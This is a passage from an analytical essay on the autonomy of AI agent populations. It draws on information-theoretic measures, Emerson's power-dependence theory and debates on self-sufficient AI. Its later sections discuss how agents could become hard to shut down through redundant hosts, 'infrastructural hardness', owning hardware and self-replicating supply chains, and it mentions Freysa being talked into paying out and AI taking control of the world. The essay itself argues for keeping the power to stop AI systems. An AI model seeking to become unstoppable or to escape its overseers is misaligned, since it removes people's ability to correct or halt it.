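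A has its own flaw, which appears with the "same" or "switch" orders. Neither the order nor the agents' present work is enough to predict what they will do next, but the two together predict it perfectly. Once the order is known, today's work determines the next day's, so A gives a full bit of "autonomy" to agents that obey every order. Bertschinger and colleagues recognise this difficulty. They call such interactions synergetic and say that one cannot attribute the result to the system or the environment alone.

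The results also depend on where the observer draws the boundary. If the coin-tossing operator counts as part of the system, A∗ rises from 0 to 1 bit, because the system then contains the order that determines the next day's work. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that A∗ and A never fall when the system grows, so finding a precise boundary would also require a penalty for size. The measures alone therefore cannot determine whether an operator is steering a population from outside or belongs to a larger system that steers itself.

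Memory raises a related problem. Albantakis tested many measures of autonomy on small simulated networks that had evolved to follow a path. In the simplest task, the same symbols always meant "left" and "right". In two harder tasks, the meanings varied at random between trials, and a network could do well by remembering which symbol meant what. For the 97 networks that completed every path, a version of A that used the previous four steps was close to 0 in the simplest task and about 1 bit in the others.

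That extra bit was probably the networks' memory of what the symbols meant, which they had picked up from their surroundings. Albantakis suggests that it might disappear if the measure included more of the past. The hundred agents could also seem to follow a rule of their own when they are only remembering last month's prompt. But Albantakis also argues against ignoring memory altogether, because memory frees a system from its immediate surroundings. Steiner and Stewart's account of inherited norms supports this, since a person who learned a language from others can use it to say something none of them said.

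### A switch that nobody has used

In the self-directed population, the supply gives 0 bits about the next state, yet switching it off would stop all hundred agents. Both are true because the measures depend on variation, and the supply has never varied. Krakauer and colleagues call a system informationally closed when nC is 0, and they point out that such a system need not be causally independent.

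A measure can also miss a dependence because nobody recorded the relevant variable. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* uses these ideas to look for individuals made of several species. It warns that the "environment" in its calculations consists of the other species and excludes non-living factors. An observer who recorded only the agents' jobs and customers would likewise leave out the electricity.

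Observation can also suggest steering where there is none. Suppose the hosting company sends a newsletter every Monday, which is also when most customers order translations. The newsletter would help predict the agents' work without affecting it.

To find out what depends on what, someone has to intervene. *Directed Information* (2026) describes the standard formal account of intervention, by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The expression do(E = off) means setting E to "off" regardless of what would normally determine it, while leaving every other mechanism unchanged. Sending the newsletter on a random day would show that it has no effect on the agents' work, and switching off the supply would show that their work depends on the supply.

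*Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) makes the same general point, that measuring a causal effect requires some kind of perturbation. Observation can sometimes replace an experiment if all the relevant combinations of circumstances have already occurred, but they haven't occurred for a switch that nobody has ever used.

The result also depends on the choice of intervention. Nihat Ay and Daniel Polani proposed a measure of causal information flow in 2008. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) explains that this measure sets the source variable at random, with the probabilities it would have without intervention. If a supply is always on, the measure never switches it off, so it also gives 0 bits. Albantakis instead makes every state equally likely.

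Suppose an experimenter follows that approach and tosses a coin each day to decide whether to leave the supply on, restarting the agents before each new trial. The population now has a third possible state, "stopped". Knowing the position of the switch gives 1 bit about the next state, because the switch determines whether the agents are running. If the experimenter turned the supply off in only one trial out of a hundred, the figure would be about 0.08 bits. The figure therefore varies with how often the supply is turned off, but any value above 0 shows that the population depends on the supply.

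The switch and the coin-toss orders now both give 1 bit, although one only keeps the agents running and the other sets their work. A further step separates them. Let R record whether the population is running. The information from E then divides into two parts:

I(E; Xₙ₊₁) = I(E; R) + I(E; Xₙ₊₁ | R)

I(E; R) is information about whether the agents run at all, and I(E; Xₙ₊₁ | R) is information about what they do, given that they are running. The supply switch is the simplest case of supplying, with 1 bit about whether the agents run and 0 bits about what they do. The coin-toss orders are the simplest case of steering, with 0 bits about whether the agents run and 1 bit about what they do.

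The same method can detect a ban or a threat. A ban on advertising emails that has always been in force gives 0 bits, just as a constant supply does, so the experimenter would have to lift it in some trials and see whether the agents began to write such emails. Suppose instead that the hosting company has threatened to close the account if the agents work for a rival. The experimenter would then withdraw the threat rather than close the account. The company's unused power was steering the agents if they now accept the rival's manuals, but not if they keep choosing the same jobs.

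An experimenter can also disturb a population's information without changing its supply. *Hybrid Life* (2022) describes how Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert "scramble" the information between a system and its environment to separate causal information from mere correlation. An experimenter might show the hundred agents random prices while keeping the servers, customers and real prices the same. If the agents soon failed to earn their rent, they had been relying on price information as well as electricity.

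These experiments show where an influence comes from, but not whether it is control. Moving the sugar in a dish changes where a bacterium swims, but nobody would say the sugar controls the bacterium. An operator's order and a rise in the price of translations could each give 1 bit of information about the agents' next job. One way to tell them apart is to make translating lose money. Agents that use prices to stay solvent would then stop, whereas agents that simply obey orders would continue until they ran out of money.

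## Would many suppliers, or owning the machines, answer the objection?

The hundred agents need servers, but they don't have to get them all from one company. If ten companies rented out similar machines and one closed the agents' account, they could open an account with another. They would need hosting as much as before but would depend much less on any particular host.

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, built a sociological theory of power around this difference. Emerson objected to calling people or groups "powerful" without saying over whom, because someone may dominate one person and defer to another. The theory therefore treats power as a property of a relation between two parties, A and B. A's dependence on B, written D_AB, rises with how much A wants something that B can provide or withhold. It falls with how easily A can get the same thing elsewhere. B's power over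 A, written P_BA, is the amount of A's resistance that B could overcome, and it equals A's dependence:

P_BA = D_AB

Emerson left open how wants and alternatives combine, but held that the drawbacks of using an alternative must count too. Like domination in Pettit's sense, this power exists even while B demands nothing. In one of Emerson's examples, a loan agency is the only source of capital for a community of home builders. When a second lender opens, the builders still need to borrow as much, but the first lender has less power over each of them.

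### One host or ten

Suppose the hundred agents earn $560 a day and spend $500, including $120 on servers. A host with no competitors could raise the rent by $60 a day, or $21,900 a year, before the agents began to lose money. Now suppose nine other hosts also charge $120 a day, and moving to one of them costs $300. If the agents' host raised its rent by $10 a day, moving would pay for itself in thirty days.

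Alternatives also weaken a host's threats. If the host told the agents to give up a rival's work or lose their account, they would do better to move if that work was worth more than $300 to them. The host keeps a little power because moving costs money.

Emerson distinguishes adding suppliers from forming a coalition. New hosts reduce the existing host's power, while tenants who bargain together increase their own. Hosts can also form a coalition. If all ten agreed to refuse AI tenants, the agents would again face a monopoly.

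Even hosts that never combine may share suppliers. Suppose the agents use ten hosts, and each independently has a 5% chance of closing their account this year. The chance that all ten do so is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. But if all ten hosts run on one electric grid, and that grid has a 1% chance of failing for good, the agents still have about a 1% chance of losing every server, and adding ten more hosts on the same grid would not lower it.

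Hosts also tend to share a chip maker. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra points out that even companies that design their own AI chips rely on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make them. Counting hosts can also overstate their independence, because several may rent space in the same building. Allen and colleagues note that many cryptocurrency projects are "decentralized in name only".

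These shared suppliers have different kinds of power over the agents. The grid company could stop them within seconds, but only by cutting off everyone else in the data centres, so it could hardly use this as a threat against them. If the chip maker refused to sell to their hosts, the existing processors would keep working for years. But a legislature or a court could single out the agents and order all ten hosts to close their accounts on the same day. So spreading across ten hosts frees the agents from the whims of any one company but not from the state, which has similar power over human businesses.

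Having more suppliers weakens the charge that the population exists at one party's will, but it does not address the charge that the population does not produce the constraints it runs on. A flu virus can use any of billions of human cells and does not depend on any particular one, yet it still makes no ribosomes. Likewise, adding hosts does not lead a population to build any more of its own processors.

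### Being hard to stop

Hu and Rong approach the number of suppliers by asking who can decisively intervene when a system has to stop or change. They call an agent sovereign if no single party can end it, and do not mean that it has a right to rule. They attribute this sovereignty to "infrastructural hardness", the degree to which the technical systems an agent runs on resist intervention, termination or collapse caused by any one party's action or failure.

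Hardness is a matter of degree, and Hu and Rong analyse it in six layers:

- the cables and data centres
- the protocols that carry internet traffic
- the blockchain
- the network that matches programs with independent owners of hardware
- the protected part of the processor
- the agent's own model, memory and keys

An agent can be well protected at one layer and exposed at another. For example, it may have sole control of its money, but a single website can still cut it off from its customers.

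Hu and Rong distinguish sovereignty from autonomy, by which they mean operational independence. The hundred agents that share one host have autonomy without sovereignty, and a rigid program that nobody could interrupt would have sovereignty with almost no autonomy. Sovereignty also depends on where a program runs, so an unchanged program could have it in one place and lack it in another.

The real systems that Hu and Rong compare are less clear-cut. Freysa, an AI that controlled a pool of prize money, comes closest to sovereignty without much autonomy. People sent it messages asking for the money, and nobody could overrule its answer. Hu and Rong call its decisions genuinely autonomous, but other people had chosen the experiment's rules and the one question it decided. Anyone who found the right words could make it pay, so a system that nobody can overrule can still be steered.

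Truth Terminal, the chatbot that received $50,000 from Marc Andreessen, is supposed to illustrate the reverse. Hu and Rong describe it as a pioneer of economic autonomy whose sovereignty was only partial, because X could suspend its account. But people shaped its output more than this description suggests. In *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, its creator told Agnew about selecting among branches of the model's output and admitted to being "unclear on where the agent is". International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* reports that Ayrey calls the posts the bot's own but filters its replies before they appear.

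Truth Terminal's finances do not settle the question either. Helm, writing for The Information, describes Andreessen's money as a gift, apparently to help fund Ayrey's project. Crypto traders created the coin that made the bot's holdings worth over a million dollars. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026), a survey of AI investment agents, found public descriptions of Truth Terminal's trades but no wallet addresses that outsiders could use to check them. The six OpenLife agents are a better example of autonomy without sovereignty. Nobody directed their daily behaviour, but the researchers could have stopped their allowance at any time.

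Hu and Rong rank Spore.fun as nearly as sovereign as an agent can be, arguing that even its developers cannot shut down an agent once it is running. This is hard to reconcile with their earlier study of the project, which described a kill switch and heavy reliance on X. If X's power to suspend an account counts against Truth Terminal's sovereignty, it should count against Spore.fun's too. Most of the agents in that study stopped running, so any resistance to shutdown they had was not enough to keep them going.

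Hu and Rong accept that even the hardest agents depend on coin markets for money and on other people's hardware for computing. In Emerson's terms, no single buyer of an agent's coin has much power over it, but all the buyers together can ruin it by losing interest. Sovereignty in this sense means only that no single party can end the agent. We can infer little from it about organisational autonomy, because the agent's protection comes from infrastructure that others build and maintain.

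### Buying the servers

If the agents bought a hundred small servers to avoid relying on a host, they would still depend on someone else. Agents have no legal status, so a human or a company would have to hold title to the servers for them, and could sell them. The agents would also be unable to leave this owner, as they could a host.

Even with a trustworthy owner, the title protects the agents only as far as courts are willing to enforce it. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) also distinguishes legal sovereignty, which is formal control over ownership and access, from operational sovereignty, which is the ability to observe the machines and act on them. Someone may own a data centre outright and still lack operational sovereignty because an outside firm has to monitor or repair it. If the hundred agents bought their servers but left them in a building that only a contractor could enter,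 they would have legal sovereignty but not operational sovereignty.

The servers would also need electricity and spare parts. If one in twenty broke down each year and nobody repaired or replaced them, only about sixty of the hundred would still work after ten years (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

Ownership would still improve the agents' position. A host can close an account by email, whereas lawfully taking someone's property usually requires a court order. Switching to another parts supplier is also easier than moving a whole population of agents to a new host.

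Owning the machines would also let the agents open them, which tenants normally cannot do. If the agents controlled a robot that replaced worn-out fans and drives, they would take part in the physical process that keeps their servers working. That comes closer to maintenance in Montévil and Mossio's sense than paying rent does. But if every part arrived finished from a factory, other people's machines would still be making the replacements.

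### From the servers to the mines

To go further, the agents would have to make the parts themselves. They could acquire a chip factory, but its machines also wear out and need parts, as do the machines that make those parts. It may seem that the agents would always need one more supplier.

The regress can end, however, if the chain turns back on itself. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, an essay for the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, describes a population of AI systems together with the chips, power stations, mines, factories and robots that sustain it. It counts as self-sufficient if the AI systems could go on making copies of themselves indefinitely after every human being had died. In outline, it would work like this:

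robots → mines, power stations and factories → chips → AI systems → robots

The robots would dig up quartz and keep the factories running, the factories would turn the quartz into chips, and the chips would run the AI systems that control the robots. Cotra compares the constant repair work to the way living bodies "battle entropy". The comparison is good because robots that rebuild the machines making their controllers seem to have closure of constraints. The population would still take in sunlight and ore, but it would turn them into its own machinery, as a silkworm turns leaves into its own body.

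No such population exists. Cotra thinks one is more likely than not to exist within ten years. Lee puts the chance below 10% within twenty years, gives a median of fifty years, and thinks there is a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

Much of their disagreement is about repair. Lee imagines a robot that works for a week before its elbow motor wears out and it has to go back to the factory. If fixing it, including making the new motor, takes more than a week of robot labour, the robots could not maintain themselves, let alone a chip factory. Cotra thinks control software limits robots more than their bodies do, and expects the software to improve quickly.

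Lee also doubts that AI systems would know enough. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because so much depends on workers' unwritten knowledge of particular machines. Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on that knowledge, and that a capable enough system could recover it by trial and error.

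Cotra and Lee also disagree about how many people an AI population would need if it were not quite self-sufficient. Cotra suggests that a few thousand people, directed by AI through cameras and earpieces, might be enough alongside millions of robots. Lee thinks the number would be far higher, because the jobs that still need people are spread all over the world. A mine in Chile, for example, might need someone on site for the last 1% of the work.

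People's power depends less on their number than on how hard they are to replace. Emerson suggests that a physicist may have higher status than a plumber because physicists are harder to find, not because their work is more useful. By the same reasoning, a thousand irreplaceable specialists would have great power over an AI population, while ten million interchangeable labourers would each have little. The labourers could still stop the AI population by striking together.

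### Does autonomy require going that far?

No human being is self-sufficient in Cotra's sense. Hu and Rong quote the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who called the individual "sovereign" over "his own body and mind", but Mill was defending people against interference and did not expect them to meet all their own needs.

States fall short as well. Hu and Rong describe a state's sovereignty as resting partly on recognition that other states can withdraw. They also cite the political scientist Robert Jackson's work on "quasi-states", countries that have international recognition but little capacity to govern. If autonomy required a system to make everything it needed and depend on no one's recognition, nothing would be autonomous, and the objection from dependence would no longer be specific to AI.

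Closure of constraints is a more reasonable standard, and human beings meet it. A person buys bread, but their body uses it to make its own blood vessels and enzymes. To meet the same standard, the hundred agents would have to make their own processors and maintain the machines that make them, but they could still buy electricity and purified silicon. This is far less than Cotra's self-sufficient population would have to do, but far more than any group of AI agents does now.

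Meeting this standard would not free the agents from other people's power. Even if they needed no human labour, an army could destroy their chip factory or a state could seize it. Making their own hardware would therefore answer the charge that they do not maintain themselves, but not the charge that they exist at another's will. Having many suppliers answers the second charge but not the first.

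Whether anyone should want AI populations to be this independent is a separate question. Hu and Rong worry that when many parties each supply one layer, each has good reason to deny responsibility for what runs on top of it. The agent cannot be sued, so after an accident there may be nobody to hold responsible and nobody able to prevent another. Allen and colleagues list unstoppable agents among the dangers of combining AI with cryptocurrency. Cotra's essay gives another reason for caution, since AI systems that still need people could not kill everyone without ending their own existence too. But Cotra also thinks AI systems might take control of the world while still relying on people for physical work, so this protection is limited. Hu and Rong want researchers to look for infrastructure that resists arbitrary interference but still responds to legitimate demands. There is a strong case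 for keeping the power to stop AI systems while their aims remain hard to verify, and keeping it need not reduce their organisational autonomy.
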